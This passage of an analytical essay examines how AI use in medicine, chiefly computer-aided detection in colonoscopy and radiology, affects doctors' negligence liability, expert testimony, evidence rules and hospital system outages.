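It is fairer to compare doctors who gave the same dose. Among the German doctors, the AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.8 points for the high dose but only 0.2 for the standard one, a difference that could easily be chance. They penalized a colleague little, if at all, for keeping to standard care against the AI's advice. An English court might take a similar view, because a judge there decides negligence claims without a jury and relies heavily on medical experts.

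Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so the results cannot show whether agreeing with AI protects doctors from liability, disagreeing exposes them to it, or both. Participants also heard no expert witnesses, who could have explained why a doctor might reasonably reject the AI's advice.

### Radiologists who miss what AI finds

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment by Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University in which 1,334 people acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

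| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

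Participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI than when both had missed the abnormality, by 23 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 15 points in the cancer case. However, the vignette does not establish that a radiologist who agreed with the AI had deferred to it.

However, the radiologist got little protection when the AI also missed the abnormality. The difference compared with having no AI was small in both cases, and in the brain bleed case it could easily have been chance. An endoscopist who leaves a patch because CADe has not marked it could not count on the missing mark to persuade a jury. These results suggest that liability encourages doctors to accept AI's alerts but gives them much less reason to stop looking when there is no alert.

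Michael Bernstein, who led the research with Baird, thinks people tend to assume that "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", as he said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false, the penalty for disagreeing with it disappeared in the brain bleed case, but the information made much less difference in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

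Real alerts can be even less reliable. In the German breast screening programme, about four in five of the safety-net alerts that radiologists accepted did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist sued for rejecting one of these alerts could use such a figure in her defence if her hospital had collected it and the court admitted it.

The way radiologists use AI may also affect how jurors see them. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment by the same laboratory, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she interpreted the scan without AI, then looked at it again after seeing the AI's result. In the first version, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with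 52.9% in the second, although the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both.

Jurors may have valued her independent judgement or thought that two looks showed more care than one. A version in which she saw the AI's result both times would help to separate these explanations. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether reading a scan twice would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality.

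If courts react in the same way, liability could help preserve skill. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the AI's result gets regular unaided practice and would be less exposed to liability if she later disagrees with the AI. But this first reading takes time, which hospitals often buy AI to save.

Without such a safeguard, radiologists may accept alerts they think are wrong. Baird says many incentives discourage them from disagreeing with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". He adds in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face anxiety and further tests.

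Patients may also be more forgiving of a doctor who does more than AI recommends. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine receiving lung cancer scan results and a radiologist's recommendation for either another scan in six months or immediate further tests. When the radiologist recommended waiting and the AI recommended immediate tests, participants' average agreement with her was 4.0 on a six-point scale. Agreement was about 4.6 when the AI agreed with her, when she had no AI, and when she recommended immediate tests but the AI did not.

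Nobody in this scenario was harmed, so it does not measure liability. It does suggest that an endoscopist would meet less resistance for removing a patch that CADe had not marked than for leaving one that it had marked. An experiment could test whether jurors are equally tolerant when removing an unmarked, healthy patch causes serious bleeding.

### Claims and complaints so far

Real lawsuits would be better evidence than these experiments. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases partly because they thought there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. Most malpractice cases settle out of court and leave no public record, as Penn State points out, and those that go to court can take years.

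NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, received 15,236 new clinical claims in 2025/26, according to Solicitors Journal's *NHS Resolution faces rising clinical claims*. It kept 84% of claims out of formal court proceedings, so English doctors may wait a long time for a judgment that clarifies when they can safely override AI.

Even a claim that mentions AI may reveal little about deference, because it could concern a doctor who followed bad advice, one who ignored a correct alert, or a mistake in AI-written notes. Such a claim would support the loop only if the patient alleged that the doctor should have deferred to the AI.

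NHS Resolution confirms in its guidance that its schemes cover NHS care involving AI. It describes AI as a support for clinical judgement, not a substitute for it, unless a system is explicitly authorised to act as one. If a system malfunctions, its manufacturer may also be liable.

Because these schemes cover the cost of negligence claims, NHS doctors may worry more about their professional registration than about paying damages. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health managers, reported that the General Medical Council received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI. The Council investigated two and closed the other six at an early stage. It received six more complaints, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The nursing regulator received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026. These complaints give clinicians a reason to be careful with AI, so they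 could become less inclined to defer to it.

British medical defence organisations, which advise and represent doctors, also warn that a doctor cannot escape liability by blaming a faulty AI and should treat it as "just another tool", according to Pye (2026), in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* adds that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may have to show that she checked it properly. Even when AI only transcribes consultations, general practices may still be liable for negligence claims arising from its use, according to NHS England guidance reported by Pulse.

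Doctors fear being blamed both for wrongly following AI and for wrongly overriding it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study of psychiatric care, one doctor said that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others worried about their own assessment differing from the AI's, and one asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

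This uncertainty could lead practitioners to defer to AI more, check it more or use it less. A psychiatrist who feared being blamed for missing a suicide might act on every warning from a risk-prediction tool. But the same fear could make her examine patients more carefully when the tool gave no warning.

### Reasons for an override

Doctors in England currently have no general duty to follow AI, according to Berz. She argues that such a duty could arise only if the doctor was using the AI lawfully and appropriately, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, had endorsed it. The doctor would also need to be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the AI had made its recommendation. Even then, the doctor could depart from the advice for a good reason.

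That reason should relate to the patient or to a known weakness of the system. A doctor might explain that the patient's condition fell outside the AI's intended use, or that the system had performed poorly on similar patients. Berz writes that "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" would not justify refusing to use an endorsed tool at all. Presumably it would not justify rejecting one of the tool's recommendations either.

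Suppose CADe marks a patch and the endoscopist decides to leave it. A note saying only "Disagreed with CADe" would give a court almost no information. A more useful note would record that the box appeared while fluid covered the patch, that she washed the area and looked again from closer up, and that the surface matched the healthy tissue around it. Another endoscopist could check her description against a saved photograph.

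A clinician who overrides computer-aided detection (CADe) should write down her reasons at the time, because an explanation written after the patient develops cancer may reflect what she wishes she had seen. Her hospital also needs to keep a record of what CADe displayed. Without that record, both sides in a lawsuit might be unable to establish whether she overrode it.

Missing records can weaken a defendant's case. Berz discusses *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), in which the court treated the claimant's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, a missing telephone log did not count against the defendant, who had no duty to keep it. Berz thinks courts could apply similar principles to a hospital that fails to preserve AI outputs or doctors' reasons for accepting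 or rejecting them.

The European Union's AI Act requires hospitals using high-risk AI to keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a missed adenoma, which can take years to become cancer. *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), an article by the British law firm Weightmans, advises healthcare providers to make sure they can establish, even years later, which version of a system was in use and how it influenced care.

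Some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the scan, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If a radiologist rejects an alert without writing down why, a patient's lawyer may later find the alert but no explanation. Requiring a note for every override would solve that problem but make accepting the AI's advice quicker than rejecting it. A hospital could avoid creating an incentive to accept by asking for a brief reason in both cases.

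Practitioners may also have to explain why they followed AI. Berz describes a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the AI, relying on it would ordinarily be reasonable. It might not be if the doctor had used the system outside its intended purpose or ignored symptoms that pointed to a tumour. The doctor may also have a duty to investigate further when the possible harm is grave and nobody can tell why the AI reached its answer.

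### Whether a deskilled practitioner could explain herself

Some good reasons for overriding AI require little of the skill that using it may have eroded. An endoscopist can notice that fluid covers the lens or that the patient has a condition the manufacturer excluded from its tests. Her hospital could also give her the software's false-alarm rate. But she cannot describe how the surface of a patch of tissue differs from an adenoma's unless she can still see the difference.

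The law would not excuse an endoscopist for leaving an adenoma in place on the ground that AI had weakened her skill. She could be liable if an ordinary competent practitioner would have recognised it, even if her employer had required her to use computer-aided detection (CADe) for years.

Lost skill could also weaken one of the better arguments for overriding AI. Berz points out that a system may outperform the average doctor but not the particular doctor who rejected its advice. An endoscopist with excellent unaided results could use that argument to defend her decision. If her unaided adenoma detection rate had fallen since she began using CADe, the patient's lawyer might cite the decline against her. Hospitals need to measure unaided performance to detect deskilling, but doctors may resist if the results could later be used in court.

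A written explanation is an imperfect test of skill, however. Sánchez describes how experienced clinicians move between rapid recognition and slower, deliberate checking. A skilled endoscopist may recognise an unusual adenoma almost instantly but struggle to explain how. A less skilled colleague could write a convincing note to justify a bad decision. A photograph or recording would give the court evidence beyond the doctor's own account.

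None of the mock-juror experiments tested the quality of a doctor's reasons. Researchers could have endoscopists explain their overrides before and after a long period of using CADe, then show the explanations to mock jurors or judges. If the later explanations were less accurate and less persuasive, that would support the claim that losing skill makes overrides harder to defend.

### Why lawyers have more reason to check

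Lawyers face a clearer penalty for relying on AI without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers stood by the decisions even after the court questioned whether they existed. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI but held them responsible for the accuracy of what they filed.

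The High Court in London took a similar position in June 2025 in two cases involving false citations. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI, without checking it himself. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their professional regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court.

A citation fabricated by AI is much easier to detect than a missed adenoma. A judge or opposing lawyer can search for the case and find within minutes that it does not exist. The lawyer who filed the citation cannot easily argue that trusting the AI was reasonable, because she could have made the same search. An endoscopist has no database to check during the procedure to find out whether a patch of tissue is an adenoma.

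Lawyers also have less to fear from overriding AI than radiologists do. If a lawyer discards an AI's draft and writes her own, the court normally sees only her version, whereas a radiologist who rejects a correct alert may leave a permanent record that the software flagged the problem.

Checking citations does not necessarily preserve legal skill. A lawyer who can no longer construct an argument on her own can still confirm that every case in an AI's draft exists. But she may not notice that the draft misreads one of them or omits her client's strongest argument, and those mistakes are much less likely to lead to a fine than citing a nonexistent case.

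## How expert witnesses who rely on AI could shift the standard of care

Courts rely mainly on expert witnesses to learn what a competent endoscopist would have done about a particular patch of tissue. If those witnesses defer to AI in their own clinics, they may describe deference as competent practice. This is the sixth link in the loop, and so far it is a prediction. The best-known rulings on experts and AI concern witnesses who used chatbots to prepare their evidence, not witnesses whose everyday practice had changed.

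### From the clinic to the courtroom

Suppose most endoscopists now leave alone any patch that CADe does not mark. A patient develops cancer from an unmarked adenoma and sues, and each side calls an endoscopist who works with CADe every day. When lawyers ask what a competent colleague would have done, both experts describe their own and their colleagues' practice of moving on when no box appears. The court finds that the defendant met the standard of care.

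Hospitals and insurers hear of the result and advise their doctors to follow the software. Later, another endoscopist removes a patch the software had not marked. It turns out to be healthy, and the patient bleeds badly. Experts testify that most of their colleagues would have left it alone. A competent doctor is now expected to do what the software advises, although no judge decided this. Every expert may have described current practice honestly and accurately.

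The standard of care could shift this way without a court ruling. Most claims settle, and lawyers rely largely on experts' reports when deciding whether to settle. An expert who tells a patient's solicitor that nobody removes patches the AI has not marked may end the claim before it reaches a judge.

Deskilling could also lower the standard of care even if no expert mentions AI. A court compares the defendant with an ordinary competent endoscopist, not the best one. If most endoscopists can no longer recognise a flat adenoma, an expert can truthfully say that an ordinary endoscopist would have missed it.

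Some experts may use AI to form the opinion itself. An endoscopist might run the recording of the examination through newer detection software, or ask a chatbot whether the defendant's decision was reasonable. This can leave a record of prompts and outputs that the other side's lawyers can request. An expert's years of working with CADe leave no such record, and she may not realise how much they have changed her idea of a suspicious patch.

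Experts who consult the same AI may agree because they both adopted its answer, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If both instead adopt the answer of an AI system that is right 80% of the time, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. A court that did not know both experts had relied on the same AI would give their agreement too much weight.

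### One missed adenoma, two trials

Consider again the endoscopist who sees a flat, pale patch, notices that CADe has not marked it and moves on. The patient later develops cancer there and sues. Now imagine two versions of the trial, with the same recording of the examination. In one, few endoscopists used CADe at the time. In the other, most had relied on it for years. An expert might plausibly answer counsel's questions as follows:

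| Counsel's question | When few endoscopists used CADe | When most relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the recording show? | A pale patch with a distinct edge, which needed a closer look. | A pale patch that the software did not mark. |
| What would a competent endoscopist have done? | Washed the area, looked again and probably removed the patch. | Moved on, as most colleagues would. |
| Did the missing mark make it reasonable to leave the patch? | No. Few of us have the software, and we don't rely on it. | Yes. It is very accurate, and we rely on it every day. |
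| How do you know what such patches usually are? | I have removed many and read the pathology reports. | From published studies of the software. |

The patient would probably win the first trial and could well lose the second, although the patch and the injury are the same.

In the second trial, the patient's barrister could try to show how little the expert knows about unmarked patches. The barrister could ask her how many colonoscopies she has performed without CADe in the past year, when she last removed a patch that CADe had not marked, and what the pathologist found. The barrister could also ask whether she watched the recording before seeing any AI analysis of it, and whether the software finds flat adenomas as reliably as raised ones. If she cannot answer the last question, the answer might be in the manufacturer's test results or the hospital's audits.

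An expert who relies on CADe at work might still recognise the adenoma in court, because she can pause and replay the recording and knows that the patient developed cancer. Hindsight often makes a missed growth look more obvious than it was, which would favour the patient. The patient's lawyers also have a strong incentive to find an endoscopist who doesn't rely on CADe.

It may be hard to find an expert who has worked without AI and qualifies to testify. Some American states require experts to have been in recent practice, partly to keep out people who testify for a living. Michigan, for example, generally requires a specialist to have spent most of her professional time in the year before the incident practising or teaching in the defendant's specialty. A retired endoscopist who had worked for decades without AI could therefore be ineligible, while a younger one who had never worked without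 it would qualify.

Courts judge a doctor by what was reasonable at the time of treatment, not at the time of trial. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal refused to judge an anaesthetic given in 1947 by what doctors learned later. But a missed adenoma may take years to cause harm, and by then the expert witnesses may have started using computer-aided detection. They would have to remember what doctors used to notice without it, and might wrongly assume that those doctors noticed no more than the experts now notice unaided.

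Many American courts used to compare a doctor with others in the same area, under the locality rule, but most have moved towards a national standard for specialists. An expert from a large hospital that relies on AI can therefore help set the standard of care for a small clinic that does not. Froomkin and colleagues consider reviving the locality rule as one possible legal reform.

### Rulings on experts who used AI

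The fullest early ruling on an expert's use of a chatbot is *Matter of Weber*, a family trust dispute in Saratoga County, New York. Judge Schopf (2024) heard a claim that the trustee had kept a house in the Bahamas when she should have sold it. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the trust would have earned if she had sold the house in 2004 and put the money in an index fund. He checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall his prompt, say which sources Copilot had relied on or explain how it worked.

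Schopf asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in the fund would have been worth by January 2021. The answers ranged from about $948,000 to $951,000, a spread of about 0.3%. Schopf accepted that the differences were not large, but he thought any variation called the tool's reliability into question. Nobody had presented evidence that Copilot was reliable, and he declined to accept its calculations blindly.

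The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that a court should first hold a *Frye* hearing on it. New York courts use these hearings to decide whether experts in a field generally accept a method.

*Weber* is a modest precedent. It comes from a county trial court, and Schopf had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons. For instance, the calculations began more than three years before the trust had authority over the house, and the later set left out the $485,000 from the sale of the house. Schopf also found that the trustee had not breached her duty, so he did not need to calculate damages.

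The case nevertheless shows the claimed drift on a small scale, because a practitioner who used AI was vouching for the custom of using it. Ranson insisted that people in his field generally accept AI for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that supported him, and Schopf did not accept the claim on his word alone.

A *Frye* hearing could become a weaker safeguard as AI spreads, because an expert who says that her field accepts a tool would increasingly be right. The effect would depend largely on what other evidence the court asked for. Schopf contrasted Ranson's evidence with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court allowed AI-assisted DNA analysis after experts had explained the mathematics at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed research, evidence that a tool's popularity alone would not provide.

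In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a case about a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) reports that he used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, and that it cited two nonexistent academic articles and named the wrong authors for a third. The state asked to correct the declaration, but Judge Laura Provinzino excluded it. She wrote that Hancock had "fallen victim to the siren call of relying too heavily on AI", according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*.

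Brown (2025), in *Judge scolds state over AI errors in ‘deepfakes’ lawsuit*, reported that Provinzino also urged lawyers to "verify AI-generated content in legal submissions". Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, an entry in an online case tracker, adds that lawyers may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI, as part of the reasonable inquiry federal Rule 11 requires before filing.

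In August 2026, a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, excluded an expert whose report cited academic articles that AI had invented, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). A month earlier, the court had sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer in the same case, *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, for dozens of inaccurate citations in other filings.

These rulings give experts a strong reason to check their references, but might not expose an endoscopist who asked a chatbot whether a colleague's decision was reasonable, found the answer convincing and cited only real articles. Opposing lawyers might need her prompts to discover that she had adopted the AI's view. But only a handful of courts have decided which of an expert's prompts and other AI-related work can enter the record, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

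### What new rules would and would not reach

In American federal courts, Rule 702 already requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) states that this rule covers any AI a testifying expert uses to reach her conclusion. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin takes a similar view in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He thinks the real gap concerns non-expert witnesses who testify about what an AI concluded.

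The committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. Suppose a hospital technician runs a colonoscopy recording through detection software, and the hospital offers the result as proof that the patch looked harmless. The technician knows how to start the program but not whether it is reliable. Under the draft of May 2026, the hospital would have to show that the result meets the same reliability standards as expert testimony, and give the patient notice. Ordinarily, it would also have to call an expert to explain how the system produced the result, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

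The rule covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, but the loop depends on experts. The rule would therefore not apply to an expert who testified that endoscopists normally leave unmarked patches. Rule 702 would apply to her, but a judge might well consider her years of practice a reliable basis for describing what her colleagues do.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Public consultation ended in February 2026, and in May Furman's committee decided not to recommend action and redrafted the rule for further study. The committee above it also declined to advance the proposal in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

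Baker Botts reports that invited speakers at a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider AI project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

England is closer to requiring disclosure from experts. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, set up a working group on the use of AI to prepare court documents, including experts' reports (*Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, 2026). The group provisionally proposed that experts should explain how they had used AI, according to Mondaq's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*.

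The final report, in October 2026, recommended that experts declare their use of AI in enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). The recommendation is not yet a rule, but in November a judge told expert witnesses to be transparent about AI, in line with the report (So, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, 2026).

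Ontario may go further. Its Civil Rules Committee has asked the attorney general to approve rules that would require disclosure of the AI systems used, their training and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The committee had earlier consulted on a process for admitting AI outputs in expert reports. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that existing rules could already cover such evidence.

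An endoscopist who uses CADe every day but writes her report without AI could truthfully declare that she had used none in preparing it. To learn how AI had shaped her opinion, a court would have to ask about her practice as well as her report. It could require each medical expert to state how many procedures she had performed without AI in the past year, and whether she had reviewed the images herself before seeing any AI analysis.

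The English courts' practice direction already imposes a duty that could help. Where opinion varies, an expert must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for her own view. An endoscopist who defers to CADe should therefore tell the court about colleagues who don't. She can do so only if she knows what they think, which may become less likely as their numbers fall.

Figures on how often expert witnesses use AI are scarce. In a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon and the Law Society Gazette, 89% of participants agreed that experts in the UK need specific guidelines on AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026), but this doesn't show how many experts use it. Medical experts are also practising doctors, and few American physicians yet use AI to assist with diagnosis. If experts resemble their colleagues, most can still describe diagnosing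 patients without AI from their own recent work.

### How far a minority can hold the standard in place

The responsible body of colleagues that *Bolam* requires can be very small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about 11 spinal surgeons in a field of more than 1,000 orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons. On that reasoning, a few endoscopists who still removed patches the AI had not marked could be enough to defend a colleague who overrode it.

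The defence could also call an endoscopist who uses CADe but regularly removes patches it has not marked. *Bolam* stops protecting overrides only when no credible witness is left to say that a competent endoscopist might have made one. Even then, a few doctors might override CADe, but a court might not consider them a responsible body if they could not explain their reasons.

*Bolam* gives patients less protection. A doctor who leaves an adenoma because CADe has not marked it can also argue that a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, and this will get easier as deference to CADe becomes more common. The patient can call a highly skilled endoscopist who works without CADe and would have removed the adenoma, and still lose. Although the rule helps prevent deference from becoming compulsory, it does little to stop it from becoming acceptable practice.

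Cases about pure diagnosis may be an exception. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a pathologist had failed to recognise a melanoma in a skin biopsy. The judge doubted that *Bolam* suits a case in which a doctor reads a sample correctly or incorrectly, without weighing the risks of different treatments. He considered himself bound to apply it, but rejected the defence expert's opinion and found the hospital liable. A court that took the same approach to a colonoscopy recording would pay more attention to what the patch looked like than to how many endoscopists would have ignored it, but would still need someone who could explain its appearance.

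Some American states have a stricter version of the minority rule. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a doctor may choose a treatment that a considerable number of recognised and respected colleagues support, even if others disagree, a rule known as the two schools of thought doctrine. This defence could fail long before the last expert who works without AI retires, because a handful of dissenters may not count as a considerable number. Pennsylvania courts have also declined to apply the doctrine to claims that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

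### When courts look past custom

*Bolitho* allows an English judge to reject even a common practice if it has no logical basis. Berz explains that a reasonable medical opinion presupposes that experts have weighed the relevant risks and benefits. Endoscopists who leave every patch that CADe doesn't mark may never have weighed these for themselves. They could answer that the researchers and regulators who assessed CADe had done so for them, but that answer would be weak if the tests had included few flat adenomas.

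English judges have used *Bolitho* against doctors who did too little to investigate. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence against a family doctor who had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital. An expert had supported the doctor, but the possible harm was so serious that even a small risk justified referral. A patient with a missed adenoma could similarly argue that a closer look takes seconds and might have prevented a cancer.

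Berz also points out that a court considers any relevant knowledge a defendant has beyond that of an ordinary colleague. If an endoscopist knew that CADe often missed flat adenomas, she would struggle to defend herself by saying that most of her colleagues trusted it. This could make the best-informed doctors more careful, but it might also discourage others from learning where the software fails.

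In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, approved its first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice, which supports US courts that want to look past custom. Restatements summarise areas of law and often influence judges, but do not bind them. This one bases reasonable care on what similar providers regard as competent, and does not treat customary practice as conclusive. A jury could therefore find that habitually deferring to AI fell below competent care, even if the habit was common.

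The Restatement still depends on providers to explain what competence means. If they all regarded deferring to CADe as competent, the Restatement's wording would make little difference. A judge applying *Bolitho* would face a similar difficulty, because she would need evidence that the accepted practice is illogical.

Some of the evidence against an endoscopist who relied on computer-aided detection (CADe) could come from people who have never performed a colonoscopy. A statistician could show that CADe misses a large share of flat adenomas, and an engineer could explain that its developers trained it on too few of them. This might be enough to prove that ignoring every unmarked patch is careless. But the patient might still fail to prove that a careful endoscopist would have found her adenoma, because this evidence would not show whether that patch looked suspicious.

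### Guidelines and their sources

Clinical guidelines could slow the drift because, unlike habits, they change only when a committee revises them. If a guideline required endoscopists to inspect every suspicious area whether or not CADe had marked it, an expert could not easily dismiss that step as unnecessary just because her colleagues had stopped doing it.

A guideline telling doctors to follow the software could also speed up the drift, since an override would then depart from official advice. Berz points out that when custom alone defines the standard of care, a doctor who tries something new risks liability even if it benefits patients on average. If deference became both customary and official, doctors who returned to independent judgement would face the same risk.

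Guideline committees also need evidence from people who can work without AI. Trials so far have compared endoscopists using CADe with endoscopists working without it, but a future trial might find nobody skilled enough for the unaided group. Froomkin and colleagues use the term "diagnostic monoculture" for a specialty in which both medicine and law have standardised on a machine's approach to diagnosis. In such a specialty, the guideline and the experts who interpret it for the court would have the same blind spots.

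A court could rely less on one expert's account by testing what ordinary practitioners see. It might ask 20 endoscopists who know nothing about the lawsuit to watch the recording without AI and mark anything they would inspect more closely. If 16 marked the patch, the defendant could hardly claim that a competent colleague would have missed it. But the test would mislead the court if the panel had lost the skill, because few of them would mark the patch and the mistake would look excusable. To guard against that, the profession could collect unaided readings of a standard set of recordings now, while enough endoscopists still work without AI, and give the same set to later panels.

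## What happens to care when clinical systems and AI fail

A practitioner who has lost the skill to work without software may not find out until the software fails. Most recorded outages of clinical systems last hours, but a ransomware attack can disable a hospital's computers for weeks, and researchers have linked such attacks to extra deaths among patients already in hospital. These outages cut off access to records, test results and scans as well as any AI, so they are better evidence of hospitals' dependence on computers than of doctors' dependence on AI.

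### How often systems fail, and for how long

*Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites a busy urban emergency department that lost access to its electronic records 12 times between May 2016 and December 2017. The outages averaged about five hours each and totaled 58 hours, roughly 0.4% of the period. The paper also cites a Salt Lake City hospital whose information system worked 99.85% of the time, which means it was down for about 13 hours a year. These figures are old and come from two hospitals, so they do not give a national rate.

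Some failures last much longer. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes a Swedish county of 457,000 people that lost its records for several days, with no clear timetable for getting them back.

The longest outages tend to follow ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation out of its computers and demand payment. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, criminals attacked 163 of 4,531 American general hospitals between 2016 and 2021, just under 4%. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports an average downtime of more than 24 days after a successful attack.

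Together, these figures imply that ransomware caused three or four hours of downtime a year at the average hospital, while systems at the urban emergency department were down for about 35 hours a year. The comparison is rough because attacks became more common during the period and some caused little disruption. But it suggests that ordinary faults account for most downtime, while ransomware causes rare outages that are too long for a hospital to wait out.

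Clinicians can also lose access to an AI tool while the hospital's own computers are working, because many tools run on another company's servers. In June 2025, a fault disrupted ChatGPT for more than ten hours. Uptime figures for a hospital's records system would not include an outage like that.

If CADe failed as often as the emergency department's records system did, endoscopists would work without it in about four of every 1,000 colonoscopies. That is far below the 700 in 1,000 at which lost skill would outweigh the software's benefit, according to the earlier rough calculation. Clinics can also postpone routine colonoscopies until the system is back. Short outages matter more in emergency departments and intensive care units, where treatment cannot wait.

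### Deaths among patients already in hospital

The best evidence that outages harm patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which linked data on ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

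In an earlier working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. They compared the death rate of patients who were in an attacked hospital on the day staff discovered the attack with that of patients who had left in the previous five weeks. People still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so this comparison alone would exaggerate the harm. The researchers therefore measured the same gap at hospitals that had not been attacked and subtracted it.

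In a comparison with other hospitals in the same state, the death rate at attacked hospitals rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21%, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). In a comparison with hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or 36%. These estimates amount to roughly one extra death for every 80 to 130 patients in hospital when an attack began. The increase was larger, at 1.3 to 1.9 points, in the 31 attacks that news reports said had diverted ambulances or delayed planned care. Among Black patients it was 2.2 to 2.3 points.

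The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died shortly after leaving. If so, the attacks changed where or when patients died more than how many died. The 30-day estimate may also be too imprecise to reveal a real increase.

The claims also don't show why patients died. In the first week of an attack, hospitals' outpatient imaging revenue from Medicare fell by 44%. Even a skilled doctor cannot see a bleed in the brain without a scan, so some of the extra deaths might have happened however good the staff were at working unaided.

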